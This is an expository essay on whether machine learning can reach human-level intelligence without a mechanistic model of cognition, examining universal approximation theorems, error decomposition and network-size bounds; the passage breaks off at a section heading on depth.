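# Whether machine learning can reach human-level intelligence without mechanistic models of cognition

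## The claim and the steps for judging it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples. In older methods, programmers wrote out the rules. Researchers disagree about how far machine learning can go without help from the study of the mind. Some expect it to reach human-level intelligence, meaning performance as good as people's across the tasks people can do, even though nobody can yet say how the human mind works. Others hold that a builder first needs a mechanistic model of cognition, which is an account, detailed enough to build from, of the parts, representations and operations by which a mind produces its behaviour.

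Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act on human wishes), stated the optimistic view early and clearly in 2016. He defined "prosaic" AGI as artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour without relying on any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of people building it above 10 per cent. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later based a well-known argument on the same history. Christiano thought the possibility was worth preparing for, but he did not show that prosaic AGI can be built.

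Some defenders of the claim seek firmer support in universal approximation theorems. These establish that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some neural network approximates the function to within that tolerance. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which opposes the claim, says people infer from these theorems that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. The paper accepts that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, but denies that this shows whether a network can learn the right function or whether anyone can even specify it.

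### What the claim does without

In this claim, "without a model of cognition" means only that the builders had no such model when they started. The phrase could also mean that nobody understands the finished system, or that nothing inside it resembles the workings of a mind, but the claim covers neither of these.

A trained network performs equally well whether people come to understand it later or never do. Researchers can study it after training much as they would study an animal, and *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* finds cognitive science most useful for this work. The essay is by an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, who has gained more from the field's experimental methods than from its specific findings about how natural intelligence computes. It also warns that a simplified description of a network can match the network's behaviour on familiar data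 but be systematically wrong on other data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more hopeful. It accepts that networks currently use different concepts from people, but proposes that people could still understand those concepts given the right explanation, though finding that explanation might take a great deal of computation.

A network trained on human behaviour might develop steps like those in a human head without anybody planning it, or it might reach the same answers by another route. Good performance does not show which happened. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses the "ascription fallacy", the inference from human-level performance to human-like mechanisms. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) note that bubble sort and insertion sort put a list in order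 by different steps, so the ordered list does not show which of them ran. They also reject "makeism", the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it. A defender of the claim can agree with them, because the claim is only that such a system can be built, not that building it would explain cognition.

### Marr's levels, and the aeroplane

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Only addition meets all these conditions. The level of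 representation and algorithm covers the procedure the device uses, such as writing numbers in Arabic numerals and adding them from the last digit, carrying as needed. The hardware level covers what physically carries out the procedure, and the same procedure can be carried out by the register's transistors or by a child with a pencil.

A mechanistic model of cognition belongs mostly to the middle level, procedure. Knowing the hardware is not the same as having such a model. Marr's early theory of the cerebellum, for example, treated it as a memory device for learning motor skills, but he later realized that even if the theory was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm.

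In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Marr's collaborator Poggio (2012) added two levels, learning and evolution, to the top of Marr's framework. He argued that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can replicate recognition without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up using. This is the claim applied to a single ability. In the same paper, however, he dismissed deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as probably "just a distraction". His reason, taken from Marr, was that a theory of neural nets is worth little until one knows which functions one wants and why. Deep learning later became the dominant method, so his general point about learning has held up better than his prediction about deep learning.

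Defenders of the claim often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping and that their builders did not wait for a theory of birds. The comparison is fair in that an engineer can copy what a natural system achieves and ignore how it does so. But aircraft designers have aerodynamics, a theory that applies to birds and aircraft alike. Marr wrote that nobody can understand flight by studying feathers alone, and that the shape of feathers and wings makes sense only once one knows aerodynamics. The analogy therefore supports doing without a theory of birds, but not doing without theory altogether. The equivalent in machine learning would be a theory of learning from which a builder could predict how well a network of a given size, trained on a given number of examples, will perform on new cases.

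### Human-level and human-like

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) briefly distinguishes human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking the way people do, by comparable processes. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) instead define human-like intelligence by behaviour. A human-like system in their sense gives the answers people give, with similar mistakes, similar doubts and a similar spread of opinion, whatever its internal processes. The word "human-like" therefore needs a qualifier each time, either "in behaviour" or "in process".

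Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine published AI tests, most of them on topics such as irony, morals and social situations, and collected answers from 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with it 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A system that matched every official answer would therefore exceed the human level on these tests but behave quite unlike people.

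The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which tasks and which people one picks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists average about 70 per cent and the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88 per cent. It also cites evaluations of agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) in which the best reached only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. Newer models have changed such figures, but the result still depends on the tasks and people chosen. The claim requires human-level performance over a wide range of tasks. It does not require a system to use the same processes as people, and it requires a system to behave like people only where doing so is itself the task.

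### Learning from examples

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a neural network as a big function made by composing many small ones in a pattern fixed by the architecture. Each small function typically multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A large network has billions of parameters.

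A network that reads handwritten digits takes an image as input and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. The target function is the mapping it should reproduce, from each image to the digit the writer meant. Nobody writes this function down. Instead, the builders collect images labeled with the correct digit, and a training procedure gradually changes the network's parameters so that its answers on those images improve. The training error is the share of these images that the network still gets wrong. In use, the error on new images is what matters, and it can be very different from the training error. A program that stored the training images and guessed at everything else would have a training error of zero but would misread nine in ten new digits.

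Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, but they give different outputs for inputs outside that set. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these functions over others that fit equally well. One useful bias here is a preference for functions that give similar outputs for similar images. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. If all the training images came from a country where people write a plain 7, the network may misread 7s from a country where people put a bar through them, even if it did well on images from the first country.

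Inductive bias complicates the dispute over models of cognition. People and animals learn from very few examples, and Poggio doubts that superior learning algorithms alone can explain this; he credits evolution with a huge stock of built-in knowledge. But that stock cannot be a blueprint of the adult brain. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, estimates that even a coarse description of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 70 quadrillion bits. The human genome, at two bits for each of roughly 3 billion base pairs, holds about 6 billion bits, less than a ten-millionth of that. The genes must therefore set a broad architecture and some principles, while growth and experience determine the details. This makes it plausible that a builder could specify a learner without specifying the mind it develops.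 It does not show that present networks are a good enough learner, or that anyone could find the right bias without studying the brain, the one natural example. A builder who picks an architecture because it trains well has still not used a mechanistic model of cognition in the sense defined above.

### The argument in steps

The argument from universal approximation runs as follows.

1. Intelligent behaviour is a mapping from inputs to outputs.
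2. Neural networks can represent any such mapping.
3. Training on data finds a network that represents the right one.
4. Therefore a builder needs no account of the mind.

The "input" in the opening premise has to include the relevant history, because a person's reply depends on what went before. Often several replies would do, and van Rooij and colleagues allow for this by describing behaviour as pairs of a situation and a behaviour, with a set of suitable behaviours for each situation. The phrase "the right one" is also ambiguous. It may mean the mapping that people produce, mistakes included, or any mapping that does their tasks as well as they do. Data on human behaviour reflect the first, but the claim requires only the second.

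The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Showing that a premise is false would not refute the conclusion, because trained systems may reach human level for reasons that no theorem covers.

### Where a trained network's errors come from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, supply the tool for seeing how much of the argument the theorems carry. They compare a trained system with the best possible predictor, which may itself make mistakes (some scrawled digits are ambiguous), and split the shortfall into three parts. Write R(f) for the error of a function f on new cases. Let *b* be the best possible predictor, *c* the best network in the chosen class, *e* the network in that class that fits the training examples best, and *t* the network that training actually delivers. Then, averaged over the random choice of examples,

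R(t) − R(b) = [R(c) − R(b)] + [R(e) − R(c)] + [R(t) − R(e)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises because the class may contain no perfect network. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the examples are finite. The third is the optimisation error, which arises because training may stop short of the best fit. The equation holds for any learner because the middle terms cancel. The example below applies the equation to the digit reader, using invented figures.

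| Digit reader (invented figures) | Wrong on new images | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible reader of any kind | 1% | |
| Best network of the chosen design and size | 2% | 1 point, approximation error |
| Network that fits the 5,000 training images best | 7% | 5 points, estimation error |
| Network that training delivered | 10% | 3 points, optimisation error |

Universal approximation bears on only one of the nine points. A big enough network could bring that point close to zero, and if nothing else changed, the reader would still get about 9 per cent of new images wrong. But something else probably would change, because on the classical account that Bottou and Bousquet give, a larger class of functions lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error for the same number of examples, and also lengthens the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence*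 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise says that approximation results concern the existence of functions, and that a good predictor may be irrelevant in practice if no computation can find it.

Bottou and Bousquet also derive rates at which the errors shrink, but only for a fixed class of functions, which leaves out the approximation error. They also assume a linear dependence on the parameters and an error curve with a single lowest point, simplifications that neural networks generally do not meet. The theorems and these rates therefore cover different parts of the equation, and together they do not provide a guarantee for any real network.

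The equation does not account for distribution shift, because every error rate in the table is for images from the same source as the training images. Barred sevens could raise the last figure from 10 to 25 per cent without changing any of the three terms, which are measured on the old source.

Representation therefore comes first, because training cannot find a suitable network if none exists. This involves checking what exactly the theorems prove, and then how large the network must be, since a network too large for any computer to hold is of no use. Next comes training the network on examples, where estimation and optimisation error arise. After that comes the question of whether anyone can guarantee the trained network's accuracy, under changed conditions as well as familiar ones.

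Two arguments that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence would settle the question if they were sound. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that no feasible procedure can learn human-like behaviour from examples, even with perfect data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* rejects the idea of a fixed mapping, arguing that some processes produce no regular distribution to learn from. Both arguments need to be checked against what engineers have built without a model of cognition, because a working system would count against a proof that there can be none. The case for building in some such model, made by Adnan Darwiche and Brenden Lake among others, is worth weighing only after that.

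## What universal approximation theorems prove

The second premise of the argument from universal approximation is that neural networks can represent any mapping from inputs to outputs. The theorems prove a slightly weaker claim, that networks can approximate any mapping that meets certain conditions, to within some tolerance.

### The theorem and its history

The standard version concerns a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output. Each unit's parameters are its weights on the inputs and a constant added to their sum, and its fixed curve is called the activation function, σ. The output is a weighted sum of the units' values. Let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs, each of them a list of d numbers, and let σ be continuous but not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function g on K and every tolerance ε > 0 there exist a number of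 units m, weights *w*₁ … *w*ₘ, constants b₁ … bₘ and output weights a₁ … aₘ such that

|g(x) − [a₁σ(*w*₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(*w*ₘ·x + bₘ)]| ≤ ε for every x in K.

In words, for any continuous function on K and any positive error, some network with one hidden layer approximates the function to within that error at every point of K.

In a universal approximation theorem, the size of the network can depend on the target function and the error tolerance. A single network size that works for every function would be a much stronger claim, and it is false for common activation functions. The most popular one today, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a hinge, so the graph of a network with one input and a single hidden layer of ten ReLUs has at most ten hinges and eleven straight pieces. Suppose the target is a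 zigzag with twelve straight runs between 0 and 1. To keep the error below one half everywhere, the network's graph must cross the level of one half twelve times, but each straight piece can cross it only once. Ten units are therefore too few, although a slightly larger network can match this zigzag exactly.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for continuous sigmoidal activations, which are curves that climb from 0 to 1. This settled an open question about what networks with a single hidden layer can represent. Ken-ichi Funahashi published a closely related theorem the same year, as did Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, who allowed any "squashing" function, even one with jumps. Hornik (1991) extended the theorem to every activation that is continuous, bounded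 and not constant. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and three co-authors proved that, for a continuous activation, one hidden layer suffices if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, traces the first proof of a result of this kind to L. Schwartz in 1944.

The "only if" half is easy to see with an activation that squares its input. If the network has one input, every unit computes a quadratic. The sum of any number of quadratics is still a quadratic, so the network cannot produce a curve with two humps, however many units it has.

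### A proof for one input

The "if" half has a proof simple enough to work through by hand, at least for functions of one input. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, builds the network out of steps. Let g be a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, and let σ be the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the weight w is large, the unit σ(wx + b) is almost 0 to the left of −b/w and almost 1 to the right of it. For instance, w = 1,000 and b = −200 give a steep step at 0.2.

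Two steps make a bump. If we multiply a step at 0.2 by a height h and a step at 0.4 by −h, their sum is h between 0.2 and 0.4 and 0 elsewhere. If we then divide the interval into N strips of equal width and place a bump on each, as high as g is in the middle of that strip, the bumps together form a staircase that follows g.

Suppose the slope of g always stays between -1 and 1. Every point in a strip is within 1/(2N) of the middle, so g stays within 1/(2N) of the bump's height. An error of at most 0.1 therefore takes 5 bumps, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 50. At two hidden units per bump, that is 10 and 100 hidden units. No staircase does better on the function g(x) = x, because a flat step can stay within 0.1 of g only while g rises by 0.2. Steeper functions need proportionally more bumps. The textbook's example is the curve 0.2 + 0.4x² + 0.3x sin(15x) + 0.05 cos(50x). Its slope cannot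 exceed 8.1, so 41 bumps guarantee an error below 0.1.

A sigmoid is not a perfect step, so where one bump meets the next, the sum moves gradually from the first height to the second. Both heights are close to the target function's value there, so the sum between them is too, and steeper units make the remaining discrepancy arbitrarily small. Some continuous functions have no greatest slope, such as the square root, which rises vertically at 0. But the proof only needs a strip width at which the function varies by less than ε within each strip, and every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has one.

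*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a version that uses fewer units. It has one step at each boundary between strips, and the height of each step is the change in g from one strip to the next. A staircase of five strips then takes a constant and four units.

In both versions, the builder takes the heights from the target function g, so they can use the proof to construct an approximation only if they can already evaluate g in every strip. Nobody has those values when g is "what a competent person would reply".

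With two inputs, a bump in the first input becomes a long ridge, because the units that make it don't depend on the second input. Adding a ridge in the second input gives a sum of h along each ridge and 2h where they cross. A unit in a second hidden layer, with its step between h and 2h, is then active only at the crossing, which makes a tower over a small rectangle. Towers over all the rectangles together approximate g. The number of rectangles grows steeply with the number of inputs, which affects how large the network must be.

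### Proofs that produce no network

Cybenko instead argued by contradiction. He assumed that networks cannot approximate some continuous function g on K beyond a certain accuracy. Sums and multiples of one-layer networks are also one-layer networks, so together they behave like a plane in space, and g is a point off the plane. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a linear measurement of functions that gives 0 for every network but not for g. By the Riesz representation theorem, any such measurement is a weighted total of a function's values, with positive and negative weight spread over K. So some spread of weight, nonzero somewhere, would give a total of exactly 0 for every single unit. Making the units steeper turns them into steps along straight boundaries, so the weight on either side of every such boundary must total 0. Fourier analysis shows that only zero weight everywhere satisfies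 this, so g cannot exist. The proof works for any number of inputs with a single hidden layer, but it doesn't show how many units a particular function requires.

Hutter explains a route through polynomials that shows why nearly any activation will do. If σ is smooth and δ is a small number, then

[σ(δt + θ) − σ(−δt + θ)] / (2δ) ≈ σ′(θ) · t,

so two units approximate a straight line. In the same way, k + 1 units approximate the power tᵏ. Because σ is not a polynomial, there is a value of θ at which none of its derivatives is zero, and so networks can approximate every power and hence every polynomial. Weierstrass's theorem, that polynomials approximate every continuous function on a closed interval, completes the case of one input. For several inputs one adds up functions that each vary in a single direction. The catch is in the 1/(2δ). As the tolerance shrinks, the output weights grow without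 limit, and the network comes to depend on tiny differences between nearly equal numbers, which a computer with a limited number of digits would round away.

### What each hypothesis does

The continuity condition matters because a network with a continuous activation is itself continuous, so it cannot closely match a jump at every input. Suppose the target is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 onwards. The network's values just to the left and right of 0.5 nearly agree, so it must miss by about one half or more on at least one side, however many units it has. A steep unit can confine the large errors to a narrow interval around 0.5. Hornik and colleagues could therefore include discontinuous targets by allowing their networks to be far off on some inputs, as long as those inputs together have very little probability. The continuity condition is even less restrictive for written language. The right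 answer to "Is this number prime?" changes from yes at 7919 to no at 7920, but there is no whole number in between, so a network can change its answer gradually across the gap.

The target must also be one fixed function. Suppose people asked to choose between heads (coded as 1) and tails (coded as 0) pick each half of the time. A network that returns one number per input will miss at least one of these answers by 0.5 or more. Language models avoid this problem by outputting the probabilities of the possible replies, so the target is again a single value, such as "heads with probability 0.5". That works while the probabilities stay the same. If people's habits change, the target function changes too, and an approximation to the earlier function may be a poor approximation to the later one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* bases its main objection on processes of this kind.

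Users of the theorem most easily forget its third condition, that the region must be closed and bounded. Suppose a ReLU network follows the sine wave closely from 0 to 10 and has all its hinges in that interval. Beyond the last hinge, its output is a straight line. If that line has the slope of the sine at 10, the network's output at 20 is about −8.9, where the sine is 0.9. Adding units does not help, because every finite ReLU network with one input ends in a straight line. A sloping line moves away from the sine without limit, and a level one is off by at least 1 somewhere on every wave, which is no better than outputting 0 everywhere. By contrast, a network with a cosine activation needs only one unit to reproduce the sine everywhere. Both kinds of network are universal on the interval, but their behaviour outside it depends on the builder's choice of activation.

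The domain must be closed as well as bounded. The function 1/x is continuous for all x above 0 and up to 1, but it grows without limit near 0, whereas a finite network with a continuous activation stays bounded there.

A defender of the claim can still choose a very large K. Some network also approximates the sine wave well from 0 to a million, and everything a person can see or hear in a lifetime fits within some bounds. But when the training examples cover only part of K, the existence of a network that is right on all of K does not guarantee that training will find it.

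### Polynomials and lookup tables are universal too

Weierstrass's theorem already shows that polynomials are universal approximators for functions of one variable, and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem generalises this to any number of variables. Hutter sketches a proof that blurs the target slightly by taking a weighted average around each point, with weights given by a narrow hump of the form (1 − x²)ⁿ. The blurred function is a polynomial, and it approaches the target as n grows.

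Lookup tables are universal as well. A table can approximate the target function by dividing the region into small cells, storing one value of the function for each, and returning that value for any input in the cell. The bump proof uses a network's units to do the same, and *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes the resulting network as a lookup table. If universality implied that networks trained on enough data will reach human level, it would imply the same of tables of stored answers, which nobody expects.

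According to Hutter, a network with a single hidden layer of 360 threshold units can correctly classify all 70,000 of the 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. This assumes that there are no awkward coincidences among the images, which a tiny random change to the pixels would ensure. But the theorem behind this figure holds for any labels, so the same 360 units, with different weights, could also reproduce random labels, from which there is nothing to learn. The ability to represent the correct labels therefore can't explain why trained networks also classify new digits well.

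*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* attributes the appeal of neural networks to universality combined with good learning algorithms. That seems right, but the learning algorithms then account for most of the appeal.

### Sequences, learning algorithms and Turing machines

The original theorems concern simple layered networks. Today's language models are transformers, networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and let each position draw on the others. In 2020, Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved a similar theorem for transformers whose input marks each token's position. For any continuous function from sequences of a fixed length to sequences of the same length, on a bounded closed region, there is a transformer that approximates it as closely as desired on average over the region. As in the original theorems, the choice of network can depend on the function and the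 desired accuracy, and the proof doesn't show that training would find that network.

A learning algorithm is itself a function, which takes a set of labelled examples and a new input and returns an answer. By the ordinary theorem, a network that reads in the examples along with the new input can therefore approximate any continuous learning algorithm. In *Meta-Learning and Universality*, Finn and Levine (2017) proved that the same holds when the builder chooses only the network's starting parameters and the network then adapts to the examples by gradient descent. This is the standard training procedure, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The proof needs only one step of gradient descent, but it assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the answer.

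The proof requires a deep network. One step of gradient descent on one example can make only a very restricted change (a matrix of rank one) to a layer's table of weights, but a stack of N layers can combine N such changes. The proof also requires a measure of error whose gradient can be used to work out the correct label. Squared error meets this requirement, but absolute error does not, because its gradient shows only whether the answer was too high or too low. If the labels are continuous, the proof assumes that no two examples have the same input.

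The result does not remove the need to design a learning method, because "any learning algorithm" includes useless ones, and the construction works even if the examples are misleading and the gradient points the wrong way. Finn and Levine call their proof for a single example simple but inefficient. Its core is again a table, with an entry for each combination of training input and new input.

Their experiments are more informative than the theorem on this point. They trained several systems to infer a sine curve from five points, using curves with amplitudes between 0.1 and 5, and then tested them on amplitudes between 5 and 10. The gradient-based learner and two rivals that took the examples directly as input did about equally well within the training range, but the gradient-based learner did better outside it. In a second experiment, they trained two networks on 20 labelled characters,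 one starting from parameters learned on earlier tasks and the other from random parameters. Both fit the 20 examples about equally well, but on new characters the first did well and the second failed badly. Inductive bias explains these results, rather than differences in what the systems could represent.

Other results concern Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follow a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that a recurrent network, one that feeds its own values back in at each step, can simulate any Turing machine with a fixed number of network units. It does this by storing the contents of the tape in the digits of a unit's value. The precision must therefore grow with the tape, and the network must run for as many steps as the computation takes. Proofs for transformers make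 similar assumptions about precision or the number of steps. A real network of 1,000 units with 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, so it cannot perform some computations on long inputs.

Laptops, like real networks, have finite memory. The result removes the restriction to fixed-size inputs, so if human behaviour is computable, some idealised network computes it. A program in any general-purpose programming language could also compute it, but nobody has written that program by hand in seventy years.

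### Two published arguments

Huang, Westover and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One* that AI without restrictions would eventually surpass human intelligence "with probability one". They reason that the brain consists of a finite number of neurons, about 86 billion, and a finite number of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each neuron or synapse turns incoming signals into outgoing ones by a function that is piecewise continuous, meaning continuous except for a limited number of jumps. By Hornik's 1991 theorem, a small artificial network can approximate each of these functions. Replacing every part with its approximation would produce an "AI twin" whose functions match the brain's to within any chosen error. They conclude that AI would then surpass the brain because computers have advantages it lacks,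 such as wider senses, more computing power and faster exchange of knowledge.

Huang and colleagues' proof that combining functions preserves the needed property assumes that the functions are continuous, meaning that a small enough change of input always makes only a small change of output. But they also stress that a neuron either fires completely or not at all, and continuity fails at that jump. Suppose that a neuron fires when its input reaches 1. If the true input is exactly 1 and the artificial parts before it deliver 0.999, the real neuron fires and the artificial one does not, so an error of one thousandth becomes the largest possible error. One could repair the argument by assuming that all the parts are continuous and that the twin runs for a limited time, and then choosing the tolerances backwards from the last part to the first. The tolerances might have to be absurdly small,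 though a twin need not follow one person's brain spike by spike to match human performance.

Even the repaired argument would not establish the conclusion. None of the paper's five theorems involves a probability, and a twin that matches the brain does not surpass it. The claim that the brain would be surpassed rests on the list of advantages, which does not depend on approximation theory. The argument is also an odd way to support the claim that learning systems can do without an account of the mind, because building the twin would require knowing the brain's wiring and how its parts respond. That is knowledge of hardware in Marr's sense and not yet a model of cognition, but it is far more than anyone now knows about the brain, and standard machine learning uses none of it.

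Bui (2025) takes the opposite side in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, arguing that general intelligence cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. He objects that the theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction. It shows that a network can approximate a function, but he thinks intelligence depends on how a system organises and reorganises itself. He compares optimism based on the theorem to saying that some possible English sentence perfectly describes quantum gravity, which is probably true but useless.

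The comparison is fair to the theorem alone, but less fair to machine learning, which has a procedure for improving a bad network step by step. Nobody knows how to improve a random sentence into a theory of gravity that way. Bui also complains that networks force data into an unsuitable form, and points to networks designed for graphs (sets of points with links between them). The usual designs cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six points, because every point in both has two neighbours. This limit applies to designs that treat all points alike. If one lists whether each pair of points is linked, the graph becomes a list of numbers, and the theorem applies.

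Bui also objects that a trained network is static and so does not learn. But Finn and Levine showed that a network with fixed parameters can carry out a learning algorithm on examples it receives as part of its input. Experiments would have to show whether actual networks do this well. And if the theorem is as uninformative as Bui maintains, the fact that it does not address organisation is no evidence that networks lack the organisation they need.

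### The objection that the theorem removes

Doubts about what neural networks could represent were once justified. The earliest artificial neurons, from the 1940s and 1950s, compared a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. A single neuron of this kind cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It would need a straight line with (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other, and no such line exists. Marvin Minsky emphasized this limitation, and Hutter blames his criticism for the first long slump in neural network research.

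Two hidden units are enough to compute "exclusive or". One switches on when x + y reaches 0.5, the other switches on when it reaches 1.5, and the output is the first minus the second. The result is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 for (1,1). The theorems of 1989 showed that networks with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded closed region. So if competent behaviour is a fixed function of this kind, some neural network can approximate it well. That network might still be too large to build, or training might never find it.

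## How large the approximating network must be

The tower construction needs one tower for each small rectangle of the input region. If the target changes by no more than the largest change in any single input, five strips per input keep the error within 0.1, as they do with a single input. Two inputs then take 25 towers, and ten inputs take 9,765,625. Mathematicians call this exponential growth with the number of inputs the curse of dimensionality. Because of it, a suitable network can exist mathematically but be too large for any computer to hold. Another construction might need fewer parts, though.

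### Bounds for smooth functions

Smooth functions are easier to approximate than rough ones. A common measure of smoothness is the number s of derivatives that stay within fixed limits. With s = 1 the function has limited slopes, and with s = 2 its slopes also change at a limited rate. If the d inputs lie between 0 and 1, a network can approximate any function of smoothness s with a maximum error of ε using a number of parameters that grows like (1/ε)^(d/s).

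Yarotsky proved this, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016). His network approximates the target with Taylor polynomials centred on the points of a grid covering the region. Each polynomial matches the target's value and its derivatives up to order s − 1 at its grid point, and the network blends the polynomials of neighbouring points. At a distance h from its grid point, a polynomial's error is at most a multiple of hˢ, so a smoother target allows a more widely spaced grid.

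A matching lower bound comes from a theorem that Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli published in 1989. It applies to any approximation method with adjustable parameters, including polynomials and lookup tables, as long as the parameters vary continuously with the target, so that a small change in the target changes them only slightly. Hutter explains the case s = 1 with a grid of (1/ε)^d cells. The target's average can vary independently from cell to cell, so a continuous rule needs one parameter per cell to record it. He considers the continuity assumption reasonable because gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps. But Yarotsky points out that the best weights can jump when the target changes slightly, even with one hidden layer.

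He therefore also proved a bound for ReLU networks that does not need the assumption. The proof uses Nᵈ points at least 1/N apart. For any subset of these points, the class contains a function with small bumps at exactly those points. A network design that approximates the whole class must be able to reproduce every such pattern, and a ReLU network with W weights can do that for at most about W² points. So W must grow at least roughly as fast as (1/ε)^(d/(2s)), which has half the exponent of the bound that needs the assumption.

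The table shows both lower bounds for an error of 0.1 and s = 1, omitting constant factors. The last row is for a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit.

| Inputs | Parameters, if they vary continuously with the target | Parameters of a ReLU network, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10³⁹² |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store either network in the last row. Extra smoothness helps less than one would expect from the formula. With s = 392, the exponent for 784 inputs falls to 2, the same as for two inputs with s = 1. But Yarotsky's grid has at least two points along every input, so however smooth the target is, the grid has at least 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, points, a number included in the formula's constant.

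These bounds apply to a network design that must work for every function in the class. A particular function may need far fewer units. For example, the function that returns the brightness of the first pixel has 784 inputs, but one ReLU unit can compute it. However, Yarotsky proved that for every d and s there is a function that requires at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d/(9s)) units for some sequence of errors ε shrinking to zero, even if the network is designed for that function alone.

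A network can also stay small if its parameters are allowed to become enormous. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, designed an activation that lets a network reach any accuracy with at most 8d + 7 nonzero parameters, or 6,279 for 784 pixels. However, the number of digits in the largest parameter grows roughly like (1/ε)^(d/s), so at an error of 0.1 that parameter would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ digits. Li and colleagues also proved that, at a fixed depth, no activation in a broad class can do better. The information about an arbitrary target must be stored either in many parameters or in very long ones. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks of a fixed size cannot reach arbitrary accuracy, however large their parameters are.

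Hutter concludes that the only way to avoid the curse of dimensionality is to consider a narrower class of functions. The remaining question is which narrower class contains the functions that matter.

### Barron's theorem

In 1993 Andrew Barron restricted the class of functions by frequency. A well-behaved function is a sum of waves that each vary in a single direction, as a hidden unit's output does. Let C be the sum of the waves' strengths, each multiplied by the wave's frequency. For inputs within distance 1 of the origin, some network with one hidden layer of k units has a mean squared error of at most 4C²/k, a formula that does not include the number of inputs.

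The proof relies on random sampling, as an opinion poll does. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the target is an average over infinitely many possible units, scaled by a multiple of C. Averaging only k of these units, drawn at random, gives an expected squared error equal to a fixed variance divided by k. At least one such sample must have an error no larger than this, and that sample is the approximating network.

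For the bell-shaped function exp(−π|x|²), C is at most √(2πd), according to the monograph. With 784 inputs, this bound is about 70, so about 2 million units suffice for a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.1. With 784 weights each, these units have about 1.5 billion parameters, which fit on an ordinary computer.

However, C can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, the function g(t) = 1.06(cos t − ⅓cos 3t) stays between −1 and 1, but the amplitudes of its two waves add up to about 1.41. If 784 copies of g are multiplied together, one for each input, and each input runs through a full cycle, the product also stays between −1 and 1. But the amplitudes of the product's waves add up to about 10¹¹⁸, and C is larger still. For this product, Barron's theorem gives no useful guarantee for any network that people could build.

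A small network may exist even when C is large. For example, a deep network could compute the 784 factors separately and multiply them in pairs. The general problem remains for networks with a single hidden layer, whatever the activation. Hutter cites a theorem by Vitaly Maiorov that for some functions of smoothness s, the number of units must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/s).

### What depth saves

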